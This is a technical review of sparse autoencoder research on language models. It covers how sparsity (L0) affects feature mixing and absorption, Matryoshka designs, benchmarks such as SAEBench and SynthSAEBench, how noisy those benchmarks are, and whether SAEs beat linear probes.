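For a small enough ε, the gain is larger than the loss. The theorem requires only that some inputs contain more than k features. In a plain TopK SAE, this is usually true even when k equals the true L0, the average number of features per input, because some inputs contain more than average. This suggests that TopK needs a k somewhat above the true L0, whereas BatchTopK can activate more latents on inputs with more features.

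The experiments don't fully match the theorems, which predict positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together, even by chance. The trained SAEs showed no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. The paper says that a negative correlation reverses the sign, but the formula doesn't allow this, since both strengths are positive.

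The missing biases probably explain the difference. Suppose the part of feature j that the SAE leaves out averages 0.3 when latent i is active and 0.1 when it isn't. A decoder bias can supply 0.1 on every input, so latent i only needs to add 0.2. If the averages are swapped, the bias supplies 0.3 and latent i has to subtract 0.2. If they are equal, the bias supplies the full average and latent i doesn't need to change.

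### The problem with sparsity-fidelity curves

In the larger toy model, the true dictionary has a higher reconstruction error than the trained one at every L0 below 11. This holds even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents have almost no relation to the features. A researcher who compared the two dictionaries on a sparsity-fidelity curve would therefore reject the true one.

Part of the gap at an L0 of 5 may come from the trained SAE's decoder bias, which the hand-built SAE lacks, rather than from mixing. A rough calculation from the features' frequencies suggests that adding the best constant offset would lower the hand-built SAE's error from 4.88 to about 4.3, which would leave most of the gap to the trained SAE's 2.73.

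This matters for the published comparisons of SAE designs. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, tested no L0 above about 64 on Gemma 2 2B. If the correct value for that model is much higher, one design might have the lower error partly because it exploits correlations better. The toy models don't show that this happened, and some improvements, such as removing shrinkage, lower the error without mixing features. The curves still measure how much of the activation a code preserves, but they can't establish that the code's latents match the model's features.

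### When L0 is too high

When L0 is above the true value, the SAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly with many different dictionaries, so nothing pushes training towards the true one.

The post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* compares SAEs whose L0 is too low or too high, using a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the feature that correlated with all the others into every other latent, and the latents for common features were affected most. At 6, some latents were slightly wrong. At 8, most were badly wrong, but the errors had no systematic pattern, and rare features were affected more.

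Training on the sum of the errors at two different numbers of active latents can help prevent mixing. In the post, an SAE recovered all 20 features when trained on its error with 4 active latents plus 20 times its error with 8. With equal weights, some mixing remained. Multi-TopK has a similar loss but gives the error with more active latents the smaller weight (one eighth), so its success at reconstruction is weak evidence about whether it prevents mixing.

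An SAE also recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and then kept it there for 5,000 more. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20, but still had many wrong latents at the end when L0 started at 2. This result supports schedules that begin with many active latents, such as the one Makhzani and Frey used for TopK.

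### Detecting mixing from the decoder

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers need a sign of mixing that they can measure without them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the similarity between decoder directions. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions will overlap. For a dictionary of M latents, the measure is

c_dec = 2/(M(M − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

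which is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. Taking the absolute value means that positive and negative overlaps both count.

Mixing features within latents provably raises c_dec in the simple case where the true features are perpendicular. The correct dictionary then has a c_dec of 0. If latents i and j each contain a shared feature with weights γᵢ and γⱼ, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ. For example, if both weights are 0.3, the similarity is 0.09.

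In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when the features had to share 40 dimensions and so overlapped slightly. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present at once on average. The correct L0 should therefore be lower for a narrower SAE.

The measure c_dec isn't very sensitive to mild mixing. Random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. If every latent also contained the same extra feature with weight 0.1, the average would rise only to about 0.018. Related concepts may also have similar directions in a language model. In that case, the latents in the correct dictionary would overlap somewhat, and a different dictionary might have the lowest c_dec.

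### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens each. For layer 12 of Gemma, they used 1 billion tokens and also trained JumpReLU SAEs.

Sparse probing served as an independent check. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a handful of latents, 16 in some of these tests. If each concept has its own latent, a few should be enough. The probing benchmark covers more than 100 tasks.

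| Model and layer | Design | Decoder similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1b, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Clear minimum, elbow near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Elbow near 200, then a long, almost flat stretch that contains the minimum |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Minimum near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Minimum near 250–300 |

The elbow is the point below which c_dec rises sharply as L0 falls. In all four cases, probing worked best around the elbow.

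This agreement is the best evidence that the toy results carry over, because the probes don't use the decoder directions. But the agreement is imperfect, especially at high L0, and the flat stretches make it hard to locate the optimum exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c_dec mainly to rule out clearly wrong values, alongside probing where labelled data exist. They see the strongest case for it with models in fields such as biology, where researchers often have no labelled benchmark.

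Peak probing performance also needn't occur at the true L0. The true L0 in *SynthSAEBench* is known to be 34, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe 25 as a good setting for most of their SAEs, which have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. At a higher L0, latents missed fewer of the inputs that contain their feature but were active on more inputs that don't, so the best value depends on which error matters more.

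If the estimates for language models are about right, most public SAEs are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is 200 to 250, while most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. McDougall and colleagues recommend 30 to 60 for most uses of their Gemma 3 SAEs. Many public SAEs also have more than 32,768 latents, so their correct L0 would be even higher if they behave like the toy model. However, the evidence comes from a few layers of two small models.

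Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect, but haven't tested, that low L0 is one reason steering with SAE latents often disappoints. Pushing an activation along a mixed latent would change several features at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text.

### One threshold or many

BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs behaved similarly at low L0. At high L0, c_dec rose much less for JumpReLU SAEs, and their probing results were much better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold.

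Suppose latent A has a pre-activation of 2 when its feature is present and at most 1, from interference, when it is absent. For latent B, these values are 5 and at most 3. A shared threshold of 3 removes all of B's false positives but misses A's feature. A shared threshold of 1.5 detects A's feature but lets through some of B's false positives. Separate thresholds of 1 for A and 3 for B avoid both errors.

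The SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma fit this explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly activations project onto each BatchTopK decoder direction. At an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of large projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. As L0 rose, the JumpReLU thresholds became more varied, while in the BatchTopK SAEs, widely varying encoder biases made some latents more selective than others.

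In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe also had the advantage of keeping their L0 near the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit the recipe, but the data probably matter too. With an exact L0 penalty, the best threshold for an isolated latent is √λ, so raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.63. Feature strengths in this toy model have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so fewer than 1% fall below 0.63, and L0 hardly changes. If the strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the same increase in λ would lower the share of present features that the SAE detects from 84% to 68%.

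L0 can therefore settle at a natural value when a clear gap separates absent features from present ones. But a language model may have many weak features and no such gap.

### Other ways to choose L0

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that describes activations in the fewest bits. For each active latent, the description must state which one it is, which takes log₂ M bits, and how strong it is, which takes B bits:

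description length ≲ L0 · (B + log₂ M)

With 7 bits per strength, a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits but loses less information. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its cost at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the bits that identify the latent by the bits for its strength instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs.

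This method can reject a latent for a combination of features even when a plain preference for low L0 would favor adding it. Suppose two independent features are each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.2, and encoding which latents are active takes 0.938 bits per input on average. Adding a third latent for "both", and using the first two only when their feature occurs alone, lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the average encoding length to 0.954 bits.

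Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. SAEs with a higher L0 and fewer latents learned small fragments, while those with a lower L0 and more latents learned nearly whole digits.

Description length can only be used to compare SAEs with equal error. At a fixed dictionary size, changing L0 also changes the error, so the method can't be used to choose between the resulting SAEs. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies description length to an image model by fixing the allowed error and counting the bits needed to reach it, but it does this to compare SAE designs rather than to choose L0. Its designs that activate latents in small groups need fewer bits than an ordinary SAE.

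Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use the length of the activation to decide how many latents to keep. If the dictionary directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the code and the activation have the same length. Their SAE therefore ranks the latents by strength and keeps the number of top latents that brings the code's length closest to the activation's. For example, if the strengths are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 and the activation has length 3.7, it keeps the top three latents, which give a code of length 3.74.

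They also prove a bound for directions that overlap slightly, but it is too loose to help here. With 12,288 latents, the upper limit on the code's length is finite only if no two directions have a cosine similarity above about 0.00008. But fitting that many directions into GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions forces some pair to overlap by at least 0.035.

In practice, the method replaces one setting with another, the weight of an extra loss term that pulls the two lengths together. This weight strongly affects L0. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, lowering it from 1/16 to 1/128 reduced L0 from 2,344 to 315 and raised the normalised error from 0.0002 to 0.13. The recommended weight of 1/32 gave an almost perfect reconstruction with an L0 of about 2,000, far more than the activation's 768 entries, but a TopK SAE reconstructed the activation equally well with half as many active latents.

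Methods that set a separate budget of active latents for each input don't determine the overall level either. *AdaptiveK* converts its complexity score into a k between a minimum and a maximum that someone has to choose, and *SoftSAE* needs a target budget.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find the optimal L0 automatically by lowering L0 during training as long as c_dec kept falling. This worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, where c_dec is noisy, responds slowly to changes in L0 and is almost flat just above the optimum.

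### Is there a single correct number?

The researcher decides how many features are present in a toy model, but it isn't clear that any single number is correct for a language model.

The right number of active latents may depend on a token's position. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many dimensions the activations of two language models vary in at each position. The number rose steadily through the text, presumably because the model has more context to represent. They argue that SAE training implicitly assumes that sparsity follows the same distribution at every position. They also prove that if an SAE can activate no more latents at once than there are directions in which nearby activations vary, it must switch between different sets of latents, even for almost identical activations, to keep its error low.

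BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents on later tokens, so this doesn't rule out a correct average. But the average would depend on the length of the training texts, and an SAE tuned on short texts might be too sparse for long ones.

Latents that are active very often may reflect real signals. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B by removing the space spanned by an SAE's very frequent latents and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer frequent latents than one trained after removing the space spanned by an equal number of rarer latents. If these signals are real, an activation is the sum of a sparse part and a part that is always present, and it isn't obvious how the second part should count towards L0.

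The number of features may also have no natural limit. In the comments on *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reader asks what happens if there are almost infinitely many features of decreasing importance. The reply is that hopefully only a few are active on any one input. But if the strengths of the features on an input also decrease gradually towards zero, the number of active features depends on how weak a feature can be and still be considered active.

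For some purposes, choosing an L0 that suits the task may matter more than finding the correct one. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses small SAEs with 128 latents to adjust for differences between texts when estimating causal effects. With k between 8 and 64, sparser codes generally gave more accurate estimates and kept more of the data, but denser codes gave confidence intervals that contained the true effect more often.

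## Does better reconstruction mean truer features?

A design with lower reconstruction error hasn't necessarily learned truer features, because at a low L0 a dictionary of mixed latents can have a lower error than the correct dictionary. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence in ratings of individual latents, tests on labelled text, and artificial data whose true features they know.

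### Ratings by people and language models

For *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked five people to rate latents without knowing which design each came from. The study covered 81 SAEs from their Gemma 2 9B comparison, 27 each of the gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs, with L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Each person rated one latent from every SAE, in random order. They saw examples of text that activated the latent to different degrees and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the latent mostly stood for a single thing. The 405 answers were distributed similarly for all three designs, but with only 135 ratings per design, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

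An automated test covered many more latents, 1,000 from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a language model, described each latent from texts that activate it, then used the description to predict how strongly the latent activates on every token of the same texts. Each latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated ones, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs.

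A JumpReLU SAE with random, untrained weights scored much lower, but its average was still clearly above zero, so a positive score doesn't show that training has found a feature. Even an arbitrary direction responds more to some kinds of text than to others, and a description can score well by fitting the examples the model used to write it.

So JumpReLU reconstructed activations better, but its latents weren't clearly more interpretable. Raters can also miss cases where a latent fails to activate, because they look at texts on which it is active and may never see those on which it should have been.

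### Splitting and absorption

Sparsity can create exactly this kind of gap. Suppose a language model has one feature for female names and another for the name "Lily". Their directions are perpendicular, and each has a strength of 1 when present. "Mary" then gives the activation (1, 0). "Lily" gives (1, 1), because it is also a female name. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both activations exactly:

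| Dictionary | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Active for "Mary" | Active for "Lily" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Latent 1 | Both |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | Latent 1 | Latent 2 only |

The absorbed dictionary needs one fewer active latent for "Lily", so a sparsity penalty or a fixed budget favours it. An ordinary encoder can produce its codes. If latent 1 has encoder weights of (1, −1), its pre-activation is 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "Lily".

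Latent 1 now represents "female names except Lily", although a person reading its strongest examples would probably label it "female names". This is called feature absorption. In feature splitting, the general latent disappears, and narrower latents each carry part of its direction.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one responded to "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent.

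*A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for feature splitting and absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs, using latents that indicate a word's first letter. For words beginning with N, a classifier did about as well with one latent as with several. For L, adding a second latent helped a lot, which suggests that the L feature had split in two. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Widening the dictionary is a standard way to reduce reconstruction error, so better reconstruction can come with more absorption.

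### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues address absorption by changing the loss and leaving the activation function alone. They name the design after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and must reconstruct the activation several times, each time using only the latents up to some point in that order:

L(x) = Σ_{m ∈ 𝓜} ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

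Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and 𝓜 is a list of increasing sizes that ends with the full dictionary size. The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch. The smaller reconstructions use only the early latents, so these tend to learn general features, and later latents can add detail.

In the "Lily" example, suppose the first prefix contains only latent 1. The absorbed latent 1 is inactive for "Lily", which leaves a squared error of 2 at that prefix. The correct latent 1 leaves an error of 1. Both dictionaries have no error when they use both latents, so the extra term adds more to the loss of the dictionary with absorption.

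The fix is imperfect because a short prefix is a very narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs reconstruct better when they mix correlated features. If one female name in ten is "Lily", the best direction for latent 1 when used alone is about (0.99, 0.11), which includes a small "Lily" component.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on artificial features arranged in a tree, where a child feature occurs only when its parent does. When a child was present, the parent's latent switched off in a standard SAE but stayed on in the Matryoshka SAE. The directions the Matryoshka SAE learned also matched the true ones with only small errors. On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than standard ones but showed much less absorption.

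### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether gains in reconstruction carry over to other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The seven designs were ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka with BatchTopK, and p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like L0. The benchmark has eight measures:

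| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with reconstructions and measures the language model's loss |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent, then predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Predicts a label, such as sentiment, from a few latents |
| Absorption | Checks whether other latents take over cases from the main latent for a first letter |
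| RAVEL | Changes latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents linked to biology and checks that only answers about biology get worse |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switches off latents for gender and checks whether a biased classifier gets better at identifying professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switches off latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse |

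With 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. But in the usual range of L0, Matryoshka did best on probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, with a lead of 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no longer ahead.

ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, measured by loss recovered, and also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at predicting a label from a single latent. Among the newer designs, the ranking depends on the measure. For example, gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-annealing SAEs but had more absorption.

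The Matryoshka SAEs in this comparison use BatchTopK to select latents, so their advantage over ordinary BatchTopK SAEs comes from the nested loss. For these tests, the nested loss seems to matter more than which of the newer activation functions is used.

Larger dictionaries generally recovered more loss and had latents that were easier to describe. But absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs also did worse on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting is responsible. To check whether the larger SAEs did worse only because the test switched off a smaller share of their latents, they switched off more, and the decline persisted.

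On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work, which limits how useful the benchmark is for small models.

### Noise in the benchmark

A ranking is useful only if the tests can tell SAEs apart. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different with 95% confidence:

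| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. When the tests switch off 500 latents, both scores fall as an SAE trains, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin also built an ideal SAE for artificial data, giving it the true feature directions and exact strengths. SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs at the usual setting of 10 latents. Chanin recommends against using either test.

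Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in their number of nested levels, with three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different version scored best with each random start. SAE papers may rely on reconstruction so often partly because it is much easier to measure precisely.

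The audit weakens the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs but doesn't remove it. Two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP. Probing and RAVEL were less noisy, although RAVEL's measure of whether an intervention has the intended effect was still fairly noisy. Chanin didn't audit the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring overall quality.

### Data with known features

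*SynthSAEBench* generates activations from known features, so it doesn't need indirect measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have about this much overlap if it stored a billion features.

The features in the data have several properties that real features may have. A few are common and most are rare. About two thirds belong to 128 trees, in which each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be present only when its parent is, and no two children of the same parent occur together, much as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child is also stronger when its parent is stronger. The features also have weak random correlations in addition to those from the trees.

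Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starts for each setting. The SAEs are deliberately too small to represent every feature, since this is probably also true of SAEs for language models. Besides the share of variance explained, the benchmark reports two measures of how well the latents match the features:

- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** pairs latents with features one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of their directions.
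- **F1** treats each latent as a detector for the feature its direction matches best. It combines precision, the share of the latent's active inputs that contain the feature, with recall, the share of inputs containing the feature on which the latent is active. A perfect detector scores 1.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs had almost identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25, and their MCC and reconstruction were close too. Separate thresholds therefore made little difference here, although they had helped on Gemma at much higher L0 values.

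Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC despite poor reconstruction, which agrees with SAEBench. This result held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied feature correlations, feature frequencies and tree depth. But most of the features in these tests form hierarchies, which Matryoshka training is meant to handle, so the size of its lead may depend on how hierarchical real features are.

The best design had an average F1 of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect detection. Logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The two averages don't cover exactly the same features, but the gap is large.

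A logistic regression probe and a JumpReLU latent both detect a feature by comparing one linear projection of the activation with a threshold. The encoder could therefore have come close to 0.974 on these features if training had found the right weights and thresholds. But SAE training has no labels, and minimising reconstruction error with too few latents doesn't lead to them.

Stronger correlations between features raised the share of variance that most SAEs explained but slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if SAEs exploit correlations by mixing features.

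The artificial data are in one sense a best case, because every feature is a direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails on these data is unlikely to succeed on a language model. Good results may still not carry over to real activations, since nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate.

### Would a stronger encoder help?

An SAE's encoder makes one quick estimate of the code, which can be provably worse than the best possible code. The difference is called the amortisation gap. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) consider activations that are exact sums of at most K features, with more features than dimensions and K at least 2. They assume enough dimensions for a good search algorithm to recover every code. They prove that, under these conditions,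 an encoder made of one linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function can't recover them all.

A case with three features in two dimensions shows why. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, at most two features are present at once, and no feature has negative strength. Every activation then lies along one direction or between two neighbouring ones, so it has exactly one correct code.

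For a latent to give the strength of feature 1 correctly, its output must not change with the strength of feature 2 or feature 3, so its encoder weights must be perpendicular to directions 2 and 3. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, so no such latent exists. A latent can't even detect feature 1 in every case, because the activations that contain it span 240 degrees and a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on at most half the plane.

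O'Neill and colleagues compared the usual encoder with stronger ones on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. The stronger encoders recovered the codes substantially better with little extra computation. In GPT-2, they found that encoders with more layers could give more interpretable latents than ordinary SAEs.

Matching pursuit is another stronger method. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses it in an SAE that has no separate encoder weights. The procedure selects latents one at a time:

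1. It starts with the whole activation as the residual.
2. It selects the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. It subtracts that latent's contribution from the residual.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made k selections.

In the three-direction example, if feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.5, the activation's inner products with the directions are 0.75, 0 and −0.75. A one-step encoder that uses the decoder directions as its weights would activate only latent 1, leaving 25% of the activation's squared length unexplained. Matching pursuit also starts with latent 1, at strength 0.75. The residual's inner product with direction 2 is 0.375, so matching pursuit selects latent 2 next, which reduces the unexplained share to about 6%. It finds both features but still underestimates their strengths.

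On *SynthSAEBench*, matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and no dead latents, but poor MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features, which overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less of the variance, but matching pursuit explained more, even though its latents matched the true features less well. The extra selection steps were apparently fitting accidental overlaps between directions.

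These findings don't contradict the theorem, which concerns how well an encoder can recover the codes when each activation is an exact sparse sum. The SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* have only one latent for every four features, and much of each activation comes from features without their own latent. A stronger encoder can reduce the error by approximating this remainder with latents that overlap with it.

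A stronger encoder finds truer features only if low reconstruction error requires the right latents. That may be true for a small artificial dataset when the dictionary has enough latents, but it may not be for a language model, which probably has far more features than any current dictionary has latents.

### Do different autoencoders find the same latents?

If SAEs recover features that a language model uses, different SAEs for the same model should tend to find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version of this idea, that SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

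One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that lowered the reconstruction error carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that raised it mostly duplicated what was already there. A latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE predicted the outcome fairly well, with a dividing line of about 0.7 for GPT-2. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

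Researchers tested whether latents can be split into smaller parts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

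Sparsity can lead an SAE to learn such combinations even when the underlying features are independent. To represent three colours and three shapes, an SAE can use six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and activate two for a blue square. It can also use nine latents, one per combination, and activate only one. A larger dictionary has room for the second option. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the right units, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

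The meta-SAE is weaker evidence than the inserted latents. It explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of each latent didn't reduce to the listed components. And even if a direction is close to a sum of simpler ones, the language model might still represent "Einstein" as a single feature whose direction is similar to that of "scientist".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and prove that an SAE with a dictionary of size m and suitable sparsity should then recover every feature whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all features ranked below m. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. The theorem requires, among other things,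 that no feature always occurs with another, although a second theorem covers parent and child features.

Researchers tested whether different SAEs learn the same directions. They used TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually almost zero.

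A match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a latent that mixes two perpendicular features equally would match either. But when Peng and colleagues compared how strongly the latents activated across texts, instead of their directions, 60–66% persisted, so the loose threshold can't explain most of the result.

They also found that a general latent lost to splitting can return. These are the shares of inputs on which the latent for words beginning with "a" was active, for three of the possible second letters:

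| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest SAE had a latent for "a" as well as separate latents for the two-letter beginnings. The larger SAEs had more active latents, with k rising from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared. In this case, splitting seems to come mainly from having too few active latents, which fits the earlier evidence that many SAEs are too sparse.

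The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. Peng and colleagues ask how many latents from a small SAE reappear in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues ask whether a large SAE's latents are new and indivisible. The roughly 2,900 directions that reappear make up only 2% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents, so many of the others could still be combinations of simpler features. Leask and colleagues also decomposed an SAE with an L0 of about 42, which Peng and colleagues would probably consider too low for a dictionary of that size.

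The theory does not fully explain the 70%. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to survive grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. Stability in the experiments was far higher than the theorem guarantees, which is encouraging, but the reason is still unclear.

Results from language models are less consistent. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random initialization shared about 30% of their latents. Delisle and Tan examined two further layers in each of eight language models and found that between 6% and 71% of latents recurred in another run, although L0 was close to 64 throughout. Setting aside the direction of greatest variance before training changed these figures by less than four percentage points.

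Matryoshka training may not help here. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that ordering latents from general to specific doesn't guarantee the same latents in every run or at every sparsity level. Peng and colleagues propose testing their predictions next on residual streams, where an SAE has to represent each token in its context rather than a whole text.

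## Do these autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

An SAE can be useful even if it doesn't find a model's true features, so researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. For detecting a concept, the main alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. For changing a model's behaviour, the main alternatives are prompting and adding a steering vector to the activations, such as a direction found by difference-in-means. The simpler methods have usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. SAEs seem better at suggesting concepts nobody had thought to look for, but that is harder to measure.

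### Detecting known concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested SAEs in conditions where ordinary probes should do poorly: few labelled examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. A probe on the raw activation has thousands of weights to fit, so with little data it can easily fit accidental patterns. If an SAE already has a latent for the concept, a classifier only has to find that latent. The main tests used JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope.

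SAE probes sometimes beat the baselines on individual datasets, but with many datasets and noisy scores, almost any method will come out ahead on some of them. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAEs to the baselines would help. They couldn't design a combination of the two that consistently beat combinations of baselines alone.

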